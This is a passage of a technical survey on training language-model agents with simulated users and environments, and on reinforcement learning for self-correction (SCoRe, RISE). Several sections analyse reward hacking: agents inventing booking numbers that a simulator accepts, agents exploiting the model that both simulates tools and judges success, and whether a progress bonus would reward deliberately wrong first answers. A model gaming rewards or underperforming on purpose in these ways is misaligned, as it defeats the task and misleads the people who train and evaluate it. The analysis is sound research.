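When a customer worried about the price of a luxury shopping tour, the imitation agents only promised to respect the budget, while the ILQL agent suggested local markets. These differences are large but come from six situations that the researchers selected because the data covered them poorly. In the travel task, the ILQL agent scored 2.6 for the usefulness of its questions and plain imitation scored 2.5, so the ILQL agent's advantage there came from better recovery rather than better questions.

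### What makes this model-based

Model-based methods usually fit a transition function to experience, but Hong and colleagues don't train one. They use GPT-3.5 to generate the transitions from its general knowledge of how people talk, so their method is model-based only in where its data comes from.

The label is still reasonable for dialogue, where only the user's responses are uncertain. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the user as the transition function. On this view, any language model that can play the user is an environment model.

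GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of the conversations, so the trained agent never tried its own replies on the imagined users. It could recombine what GPT-3.5 had written, but it couldn't find out how a user would react to something new. A simulator that responds during training removes this limit, but the agent can then exploit the simulator's flaws.

### CollabLLM's simulated future

*CollabLLM*, which rewards replies for how simulated continuations turn out, works this way. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal $g$, and Wu and colleagues define the reward for a reply $m$ as

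$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\bigl[R^*(h, m, \text{future} \mid g)\bigr].$$

The score $R^*$ adds task success and a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty of at most 1 for the amount of text the user had to read and write. Simulating two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computation.

In one programming task, a draft based on wrong assumptions and a reply that first asked about them both scored zero on immediate success. When two or three further turns were simulated, the reply that asked scored much higher, because the user's answers led to correct code.

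The model trained on programming also asked for clarification more often on other tasks, including when it wasn't needed. On a reading test with both ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

In the study with 201 people, participants wrote a document over at least eight turns. They were more satisfied and finished faster with the trained model than with the untrained one. They also finished 15.6% faster than with the untrained model prompted to ask questions. The prompted model often asked unnecessary questions, and some participants complained that the trained model also asked for information they had already given.

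### How simulated users differ from people

Language models prompted to play users are easier to work with than real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer, on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and shop service. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's turns, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators often gave all the details at once, and when something went wrong they often changed approach where a real customer might complain. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

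The participants were playing roles too, and real customers may be even more difficult. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) raises this limitation of such comparisons.

The size of the error also depends on the user and the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that plays the user shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Success rates with simulated users were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones. Simulated users matched real users least well when the real users spoke Indian English or African American Vernacular English.

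In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants made worse simulated users, and trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's side instead. With UserLM as the user, GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic behaviour, but some of it may come from the simulator's own mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter UserLM on τ-bench, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. They attribute the low success rates with such specialised simulators to poor instruction-following.

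A simulated user can sound human without reacting as a human would. In *TRACER* (2026), judges who saw a real and a simulated dialogue side by side picked out the simulated one over 98% of the time when it came from a general-purpose model, but did no better than chance when it came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) points out that a simulator can push back as often as people do without pushing back more when the assistant gives it a reason to. That failure matters more for training than sounding artificial, because reinforcement learning depends on how differently users respond to better and worse replies. Rating every reply one point too high doesn't change the ranking, but if simulated users accept a presumptuous answer as readily as a careful one, training won't favor the careful one.

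### Trained on simulators, tested on people

Suh and colleagues measured how these flaws affect an assistant. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO several times, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model after supervised training on the human messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On writing tasks, 283 people compared the assistants' replies side by side, two at a time, at every turn.

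| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | People's preference over untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points in simulation but made no difference that people could detect. The choice of simulator can't fully explain this gap, because the same assistant also gained 12 points with the fine-tuned user. The same two judge models supplied both the training reward and these scores, so the assistant had probably also learned to write responses that those models score highly.

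Larger user simulators produced significantly better assistants when they were fine-tuned, but not when they were role-playing models. On a benchmark of real requests, an assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained assistant 75% of the time, compared with 68% for a 14-billion-parameter simulator. Giving the role-playing model real opening messages and varied personas raised its assistant's win rate, but only to 61%. Fine-tuned simulators did badly on τ-bench, perhaps because the simulated customer there has to follow detailed instructions, whereas Suh and colleagues tested open conversation like that in WildChat.

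*CollabLLM* used a role-playing simulator and people preferred the result, so such simulators can be useful. Its assistant was larger than the other study's, and its reward included task success and the user's effort as well as a judge's opinion. The two studies used the same kinds of writing task, so the reward is a plausible reason for the different outcomes, but nobody has isolated its effect.

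Pranav M R and colleagues also succeeded with a prompted simulator. They removed some of the details from descriptions of photographs and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to recover them by questioning a simulated user who had the full description. The simulator only had to answer truthfully and volunteer nothing, which is much easier than behaving like a person. The reward was the share of missing details that appeared in the final text. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised recovery from 28% to 78%. Recovery without questions stayed near 14%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

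In a preregistered study, 76 people described pictures to the assistant and stopped answering whenever they liked. With the trained version, the final images and descriptions matched the originals more closely, and people gave an average of 2.81 answers instead of 4.90. Each exchange was longer, so the dialogue grew from 195 to 267 words, but a round took 440 seconds instead of 534.

More varied simulated users may help even without reinforcement learning. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used an evolutionary search to write personas that behaved more like people, such as by giving one detail at a time. In 239 live chats with 36 people, a customer-service agent given supervised training on successful conversations with these personas completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained on the default simulator. If the chats were split about evenly between the two agents,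 the 6.9-point gain has a standard error of around 6 points, so it is uncertain.

Researchers' guesses about how users behave can be wrong. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version of their assistant on simulated users who lost patience at random, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It did no better with impatient simulated users than the version trained on patient ones. Real participants stopped sooner with the assistant that asked better questions, a pattern that the random model didn't capture. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough.

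## Learned simulators for agents that use tools

An agent that learns on a live website may place an order or change an account in a way that nobody can undo. Many software systems are also slow to run or hard to reset between attempts. A simulator avoids these problems. Simulations of software are also easier to check than simulations of people, because developers can record what a program returned and compare the prediction with it.

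The simulator is an environment model, which predicts the next observation from the history $h_t$ and the agent's action $a_t$:

$$\hat o_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t).$$

A learned simulator predicts the observation that follows an agent's action, such as a web page, the output of a command or a reply from a booking system. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such simulators text world models in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*. Developers can prompt an existing language model to act as one, or fine-tune a model on recorded transitions. Once the predicted observation is added to the history, the agent can act again, so it can complete a whole trajectory without the real software.

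The classical way to use such a model is Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1991. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) sets out the general loop:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, and the system stores what happened.
2. The environment model trains on the stored transitions.
3. The agent acts in the model, which produces simulated trajectories.
4. The policy learns from the simulated trajectories. In Sutton's version it learns from the real ones too.

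If the agent takes five simulated steps for every real one, 1,000 real steps give it 6,000 to learn from. The simulated steps let the policy train on what the simulator has already learned, but they add no new facts about the environment. Most systems for language-model agents run only part of this loop.

### Replacing the environment during training

Simia-RL skips the first two steps. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) prompts OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate the software, without training it to do so. The prompt contains the tool descriptions, the format of their outputs, the interaction so far and one example trajectory. In one example, an agent looked up an airline customer, and the simulator, which had no customer database, invented a plausible email address, date of birth and credit card. At the end, o4-mini also judges whether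 the agent succeeded and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent is trained on these rewards with GRPO.

One test used OfficeBench, whose tasks involve programs such as Word, Excel and a calendar. The agent first learned to imitate 30,000 trajectories that language models had generated from 76 recorded ones. It then practised tasks that need one application during reinforcement learning, while the test tasks needed two or three. The table shows success rates in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

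| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 10.9 |
| Imitating the 76 recorded trajectories | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| Imitating the invented trajectories | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| The same, then GRPO in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| The same, then GRPO in the simulator | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. The simulator's lead over the real environment is also small. The percentages suggest that each test set had only about 50 tasks, so the lead is two or three tasks in each. Li and colleagues say it may come from the error messages, since the real software returned a short, fixed one while the simulator explained that a meeting clashed with a lunch break. Here the agent may have learned more because the simulator did not reproduce the real software accurately.

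On τ²-Bench, a revised version of τ-bench, simulated reinforcement learning raised the same model's average score by 2.7 points and Qwen3-8B's by 1.7 points. The researchers did not compare it with real training on this benchmark.

DreamGym (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*) first trains its simulator by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on recorded transitions. The simulator learns to write out its reasoning and then predict the next state and reward. It also reads the most similar past transitions from a buffer, which starts with real recordings and grows with simulated ones. States are simplified, so a shop page becomes a clean list of its elements instead of raw HTML.

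The same model creates new practice tasks by writing harder variants of the tasks where the agent's rewards vary most. When the reward is only success or failure, these are the tasks the agent solves about half the time. Without the new tasks, the success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%.

The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters. WebArena tests agents on copies of real websites.

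| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| GRPO in DreamGym | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| GRPO in DreamGym, then in the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |

The zero leaves out the recorded transitions on which the simulator itself trained. Even so, DreamGym matched real training on WebShop without new interaction. On ALFWorld, real training was 5.5 points better, and the agents trained in DreamGym did no better than those that had simply imitated recordings. WebArena is slow and hard to reset, so GRPO in the real environment gained almost nothing there. (The paper's text gives success rates above 30% on WebArena, but its own table shows 9–15%. The 30% presumably refers to the relative improvement.)

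The best use of DreamGym seems to be simulated training followed by a short phase of real training. This needs 94% fewer real steps than full real training. Including the PPO runs, it scored higher than full real training in nine of 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, and the other three differences were small.

### Looking ahead before acting

An agent can also consult the simulator while it works. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the agent and a fine-tuned simulator alternate for $K$ steps before each real action. The agent then chooses its action with both the present state and the imagined trajectory in view:

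$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta\bigl(\cdot \mid s_t, \hat\tau_t^{(K)}\bigr).$$

At every turn, the agent chooses how many steps, $K$, to look ahead. If $K = 0$, it acts without looking ahead. A larger $K$ takes more computation and relies on less accurate predictions, so the best $K$ depends on the situation.

Recorded demonstrations contain the expert's action $a^*$ but not how far ahead the agent should look. The researchers therefore tried each horizon and kept the one that best predicted the expert's action, with a charge of $\lambda$ for each imagined step:

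$$\tilde K = \arg\max_k \Bigl[\log p\bigl(a^* \mid s, \hat\tau^{(k)}\bigr) - \lambda k\Bigr].$$

Suppose the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 20% with no lookahead, 50% with two steps and 55% with four. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are −1.61, −0.89 and −1.00, so the label is two steps, which has the highest score. The agent first learns from these labels by imitation. An actor-critic stage in the real environment then improves both its actions and its choice of $K$, with a small reward penalty for each imagined step and each turn.

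Another version leaves the agent untrained and asks it to reflect on the simulated future. With Qwen3-8B, this version solved 41.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 19.3% for ordinary prompting without a simulator. Part of the gain may come from knowledge of the environment, since only the simulator had been trained on expert demonstrations.

The fully trained version scored 88.6%, compared with 70.7% for plain imitation. Without the reinforcement learning stage, it scored 71.4%, so lookahead and supervised training together barely improved on imitation. One possible reason is that the imagined trajectories for the labels used the expert's own actions and so partly revealed the answer. The imitation baseline had no reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how much lookahead contributed to the final score.

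*Imagine-then-Plan* could help an agent avoid serious mistakes after training by letting it notice them in the simulator first. It doesn't reduce real interaction during training, because its last stage takes place in the real environment.

### Learning to predict before learning to act

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces RWML, which trains the agent itself, rather than a separate simulator, to predict the results of its actions, on the theory that an agent with accurate expectations will choose better.

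The agent first attempts each task several times in the real environment. Each turn supplies a history, an action and the state $s_{t+1}$ that followed. The agent then reads the history and the action, reasons, and writes a prediction $\hat s_{t+1}$. An embedding model $E$, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, supplies the reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\bigl(E(\hat s_{t+1}), E(s_{t+1})\bigr) < \tau_d, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

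Here $\cos$ measures the similarity of the two lists and $\tau_d$ is a fixed threshold. The first round of GRPO trains the agent on this reward, and the second trains it on task success. The first round leaves out most of the easily predicted transitions.

The table shows success rates in per cent, with Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
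| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Predicting the next state word by word | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Predicting its meaning (RWML) | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Word-by-word prediction, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Training on prediction alone, with no reward for finishing tasks, more than doubled the agent's success rate on ALFWorld. A control run that rewarded only correct formatting reached 15.1%, so practice at the output format doesn't explain the gain. On τ²-Bench, the share of tool calls with made-up names or wrong arguments fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

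Word-by-word training on the same transitions made the agent worse. It also damaged unrelated abilities. After training on ALFWorld, the agent's score on a general knowledge test fell by 10.1 points, compared with 2.4 points for RWML. Besides measuring accuracy differently, the word-by-word version had no reasoning to learn from, so the wording of the predictions may be only part of the cause.

RWML needs more real interaction than ordinary reinforcement learning, with three extra attempts per training task on ALFWorld and six on τ²-Bench. These attempts need no reward, so they are easier to collect where success is hard to check. The method's effectiveness also depends on the starting model. On τ²-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B learned to predict states but struggled to use what it had learned to make better decisions.

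*Dyna-Think* (2025) is closer to Sutton's Dyna loop. It collects real trajectories during training and uses them to train a single model, first to predict the environment and then to act in it.

### How errors add up and how agents exploit them

If a simulator is faithful on 95% of turns and its errors are independent, a ten-turn trajectory is entirely faithful only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). For a 64-turn software-engineering task, this falls to about 4%. Even a simulator that is faithful on 99% of turns would get all 64 turns right only about 53% of the time.

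A simulator's errors aren't independent. If it fails to record that the agent has picked up a knife, later predictions build on the mistake. But many errors are harmless, such as a wrong price for a product that the agent ignores.

The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues cites single-step accuracy of about 99% in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, whose states are short and follow fixed rules. Web pages are harder to predict. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator of websites that matched 97% of changes within a page. About 36% of actions led to a new page, and roughly 12% of those predictions were completely wrong. Together, these figures imply that about 94% of single-turn predictions are acceptable, so about 72% of five-turn trajectories and 53% of ten-turn ones would be free of serious errors. These estimates are rough because the two kinds of prediction were scored differently.

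Simulator errors that favour a particular action are more dangerous than random ones, because reinforcement learning reinforces that action. Suppose that looking up a booking number and then cancelling the booking works 60% of the time. A real system would reject an invented number, but a simulator without the booking database accepts one 70% of the time. In the simulator, inventing a number therefore gets a higher average reward than looking it up. The agent learns to invent numbers, which fails on the real system, and more training in the simulator strengthens the habit. Simia-RL has an additional weakness because o4-mini both simulates the tools and judges success. If an agent learns to elicit a false tool response from o4-mini, o4-mini may also judge the result a success.

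*LOGIGEN* (2026) compares two agents trained with a language model simulating the user. The simulator ran at a low temperature for the first agent, which made its replies more predictable, and at a high temperature for the second. The first agent's reward rose faster and higher, but tests with other models as the user showed that it had overfitted. It had learned to phrase questions in ways that drew favourable replies from that particular simulator. Varying the simulator's behaviour reduced the overfitting.

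### Keeping the simulation close to reality

*DynaWeb* limits errors by capping simulated trajectories at five steps and replacing half of them with real expert trajectories. The simulated trajectories start from states in real recordings, including some in the middle of a task, so the agent can still practise the later stages.

Both measures affected performance in the experiments. Success was highest with simulated stretches of four to five steps. Agents learned too little about multi-step tasks from shorter stretches, and longer ones contained too many errors. *Imagine-then-Plan* found a similar pattern with fixed lookahead, where success peaked at three steps. In *DynaWeb*, agents that trained only on simulated trajectories tended to do worse than the imitation model they started from. With about 40% real trajectories they did much better, and adding more real data helped less and less.

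This training, which involved no new interaction with websites, raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate on WebArena tasks from 15.8% to 31.0%. The best competing method, which collects attempts on real sites and learns from them offline, reached 26.7%. Replacing the trained simulator with the same language model before it was fine-tuned lowered the agent's success rate to 20.9%. A prompted simulator was enough for Simia-RL's office tasks, but Ding and colleagues' result suggests that websites require one that has learned how the sites behave.

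Simulators can also train on a better measure of accuracy than word matching. RWML rewards predictions that paraphrase the true state, and the same idea works for separate simulators. But a prediction can be close in meaning and still useless. If a simulated results page omits only the grey shirt the agent is looking for, its embedding may barely change. To address this, Li, Wang and colleagues describe BehR, a method that measures how likely a fixed agent is to choose the action recorded in the real trajectory after seeing the true state and after seeing the predicted one. The smaller the difference, the higher the simulator's reward.

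Using a language model as the judge is riskier. In the RWML experiments, training with a judge that gave partial credit left the success rate on ALFWorld at 3.6%, lower than the untrained model's, and the judge sometimes rewarded responses that exploited its weaknesses.

Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they must fill in the first field of a database record before the last. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) instead uses models that start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several rounds, in any order. If a delivery record has to end with a given arrival date, such a model can fill in the depot first and then a service and fee that fit.

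During training, the system hides each token of the true next observation $x$ with probability $u$, which gives a partly masked text $x_u$. The model learns to restore the hidden tokens:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{1}{u} \sum_{k \text{ masked}} \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_u, h, a)\Bigr].$$

The factor $1/u$ stops heavily masked texts, which have more tokens to restore, from dominating the loss.

Deshpande fine-tuned diffusion and ordinary simulators on 239,403 trajectories and used them to train three small agents with GRPO. The simulators' training data did not include the test environments, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and AppWorld. An 8-billion-parameter diffusion simulator produced better agents than a 27-billion-parameter ordinary one in all nine combinations of agent and environment, by 5.3 points on average. The smallest agent, with 1.2 billion parameters, improved from 5.7% to 53.6% on ALFWorld.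 These results compare simulators with each other, so they don't show how close the agents came to what training in the real environments would have achieved.

The diffusion simulator's advantage seems to come mainly from its greater variety. With the ordinary simulator, 47.3% of GRPO groups had identical rewards, so the agent learned nothing from them, compared with 34.6% for the diffusion simulator. The two simulators differed less in accuracy. The share of states that passed automatic checks fell from 96.8% in the first five turns to 91.7% after turn 25 for the diffusion simulator, and from 96.1% to 89.4% for the ordinary one. The diffusion simulator mentioned nonexistent items less often, but it corrupted identifiers and repeated pages of results more often.

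Writing order is also an incomplete explanation. One of the diffusion models, WeDLM-8B, kept the left-to-right attention of the ordinary model it was built from and still beat that model on 11 of 12 accuracy measures.

When software follows exact rules, a language model can instead write the simulator once as a program. Li, Wang and colleagues recommend this for games, tool interfaces and other systems with fixed transitions. The program stores details such as whether the agent is holding a knife, so they aren't lost between steps, and developers can test it before training starts. It can still contain bugs for an agent to exploit, and each new environment needs its own program. Everyday knowledge and less common website behaviour are too open-ended to program, so simulating them still requires a language model.

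## Training a model to correct its own answers: SCoRe

Self-correction training needs no simulator, because the same instruction to revise follows every first attempt. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), which uses an answer checker only during training.

In one example, the model has to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. In its first attempt, the model correctly computes 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gives the remainder as 1. In its second attempt, it replaces 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and correctly gives the remainder as 3.

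SCoRe takes most of its method from earlier work. Like ArCHer, it has a higher level for whole attempts and a lower level for tokens, but it has no critic. It updates the policy using REINFORCE with a KL penalty and uses the average reward of other samples as the baseline.

### Asking for a revision

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defined intrinsic self-correction and tested whether prompting alone could produce it. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

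| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school word problems (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer about three quarters of the time. When it did change its answer, it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

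Earlier papers had reported large gains, but their systems used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Most of that gain requires no skill at revising. Each question has five options, so a model that picked an untried option at random each time it was told its answer was wrong, up to twice, would reach 87.9%. Other gains came from a weak first prompt. On a constrained writing task, putting the full instructions in the first prompt raised the first answer's score from 53.0 to 81.8, and revision then lowered it to 75.1.

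The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks using prompted feedback. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues instead that prompting works if the sampling temperature is zero and the prompt doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong. These conditions may help, but they aren't sufficient. Huang and colleagues ran Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo at temperature zero, with a prompt saying that the answer could be correct or incorrect, and both models still got worse.

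### Learning from improved attempts: RISE

*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains models to revise their answers, using a method called RISE. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and RISE obtains a better version of each, either from a stronger model or by picking the best of 16 samples from the model itself. The model then learns by imitation to write the better version after its own earlier attempts, with more weight on versions that score above the average for that problem.

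The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in per cent. Both votes use five answers, so they cost about the same number of attempts.

| Model and source of better versions | First attempt | Vote over five independent attempts | Vote over five successive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, stronger model | 37.3 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B, stronger model | 35.3 | 50.6 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B, own samples | 36.8 | 44.4 | 39.5 |
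| Llama-3-8B, own samples | 65.6 | 80.7 | 73.8 |

With a stronger model as the teacher, successive attempts beat independent ones by 4.0 and 8.6 points, so revision helped beyond the benefit of voting. Without a teacher, successive attempts did worse than independent ones. The RISE paper reports a gain of 6.6 points for Mistral from training on its own samples, but the paper's columns give 2.7. Qu and colleagues had computing power for only one round of training on a model's own samples, and expected more rounds or online reinforcement learning to help. SCoRe, which shares an author with RISE, trains the model without a teacher.

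### Why imitating corrections fails

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised training on two-attempt records that Gemini 1.5 Flash had produced on MATH, a set of competition problems. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a kind of filtered behaviour cloning, kept only records in which a right second attempt followed a wrong first one, and repeated the process three times. Pair-SFT instead built artificial records by placing a wrong solution before a right one to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding records in which both attempts were right.

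The table gives percentages of all test problems. "Repaired" means wrong at first and right afterwards, and "spoiled" means the reverse.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-to-right records | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
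| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right records | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In every STaR record the answer changes, so the training data has no examples of leaving a right answer alone. After training, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than it had before. Adding records in which a right answer stays right fixed most of this problem but halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With Pair-SFT, the same addition produced a model that never corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one.

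Kumar and colleagues call this tendency behaviour collapse, where the model learns to make a good first attempt and then revise it little or not at all. They also measured how much of the text changed between attempts. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, while the models trained by imitation often changed nothing.

Imitation also suffers from distribution shift. The records contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes the model, so it makes different ones. To measure the effect, the researchers gave the Pair-SFT model first attempts from the original model and first attempts it had just written itself. As training went on, it corrected more of the original model's mistakes and fewer of its own. REFUEL addresses the same problem in dialogue by training on histories from the current policy.

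The results on code fit this explanation. Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as SCoRe (60.6%), but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. This comparison is less controlled because the two tests also use different programming problems.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning stops revising too

On-policy reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift because the model always trains on its current mistakes. Kumar and colleagues tested it by rewarding only the second attempt. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them didn't widen, and the model soon rarely changed its answer.

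They explain this by pointing out that two strategies can score equally well on the training problems. The model can learn to find and repair mistakes, or it can learn to answer correctly the first time and then repeat itself. A model that has memorised the training answers gets full reward by repeating them, but only learning to find and repair mistakes helps with new problems.

This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in the published training curves is only about 50–60%, so correcting wrong answers would still have earned more reward. A simpler reason may be that the untrained model corrects about 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 30% of its right ones. If it just copied its first attempt, second-attempt accuracy would rise from 41.4% to 52.6% without the model learning to find any mistakes. Once it copies, successful corrections become rare, and REINFORCE has few examples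 to reinforce. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that a model has a strong incentive to repeat its first attempt when nothing tells it whether that attempt was right.

### Two stages

SCoRe's first stage trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Stage I maximises

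$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[r_2 - \beta_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The penalty covers only the first attempt at problem $x$. Its weight $\beta_2$ was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary KL penalty, which also applies. Copying the first answer is still rewarded at the start of this stage, but it can't raise the second attempt's accuracy much above 53%, because the first attempt hardly improves. The model has to correct mistakes to get a higher reward. In the experiments, it kept proposing different answers on the second attempt, whereas with ordinary training it had stopped doing so.

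The strict penalty doesn't suit every model. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) found that the penalty grew out of control in small code models and drove the reward to zero.

Stage II trains both attempts, with the ordinary KL penalty on each. It also adds a bonus for progress, $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, to the second attempt's reward. With $\alpha = 2$, the rewards before the KL penalty are:

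| First attempt | Second attempt | $r_1 + r_2$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The experiments used $\alpha = 10$, which gives totals of 11, 2, 0 and −9.

### Does the bonus reward failing first?

The total is $(1+\alpha)\,r_2 - (\alpha-1)\,r_1$, so when $\alpha$ is above 1, a correct first attempt lowers it. A model trained on the total would benefit from making a mistake on purpose if it could correct the mistake often enough. To earn more on average than the 2 it would get for being right twice, the model would have to correct the mistake more than two thirds of the time with $\alpha = 2$, but only more than about 18% of the time with $\alpha = 10$.

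The paper's appendix shows that SCoRe avoids this by setting the discount factor to 0, so tokens in the first attempt get credit only for $r_1$. Only tokens in the second attempt get credit for the bonus, and they can't change whether the first attempt was right. Training therefore never directly rewards a wrong first attempt. It also never rewards a first attempt for making the second one easier. In the football example, by contrast, the question earns credit for the answer that follows.

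Dividing the credit also changes what the bonus does. Because $r_1$ is fixed before the second attempt begins, the term $-\alpha r_1$ acts as a baseline and doesn't change the expected gradient. This leaves $r_2$ multiplied by $1+\alpha$. On average, the bonus with $\alpha = 10$ only makes the second attempt's correctness count 11 times as much, relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty.

The bonus can still matter in a single batch. A second attempt earns 11 if it repairs a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a right answer, and −10 if it spoils a right answer. Repairs therefore stand out more than they would if every right second attempt earned 11. Kumar and colleagues compared the bonus with no bonus, but not with multiplying $r_2$ by 11, so it isn't clear that rewarding progress was what helped.

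The same network produces both attempts, so training on the second could still make the first worse. SCoRe's results show little sign of this. First-attempt accuracy rose by 7.4 points on MATH and fell by 1.3 points, or two problems, on the programming test HumanEval. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which also rewards corrections and compares its method with SCoRe, reports seeing models degrade their first answers in its own codebase, though the trained models it evaluates showed no fall in first-answer accuracy.

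Kumar and colleagues also tried a discount of 0.8 with $\alpha = 1$, which gives the first attempt some credit for the second. The model stopped revising, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. This experiment doesn't test whether the model would learn to get the first attempt wrong on purpose, because the first attempt's return was $0.2\,r_1 + 1.6\,r_2$, which for the same $r_2$ is higher when the first attempt is right. With $\alpha = 10$, the return would have been $-7\,r_1 + 8.8\,r_2$, which is higher when the first attempt is wrong.

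### Potential-based shaping

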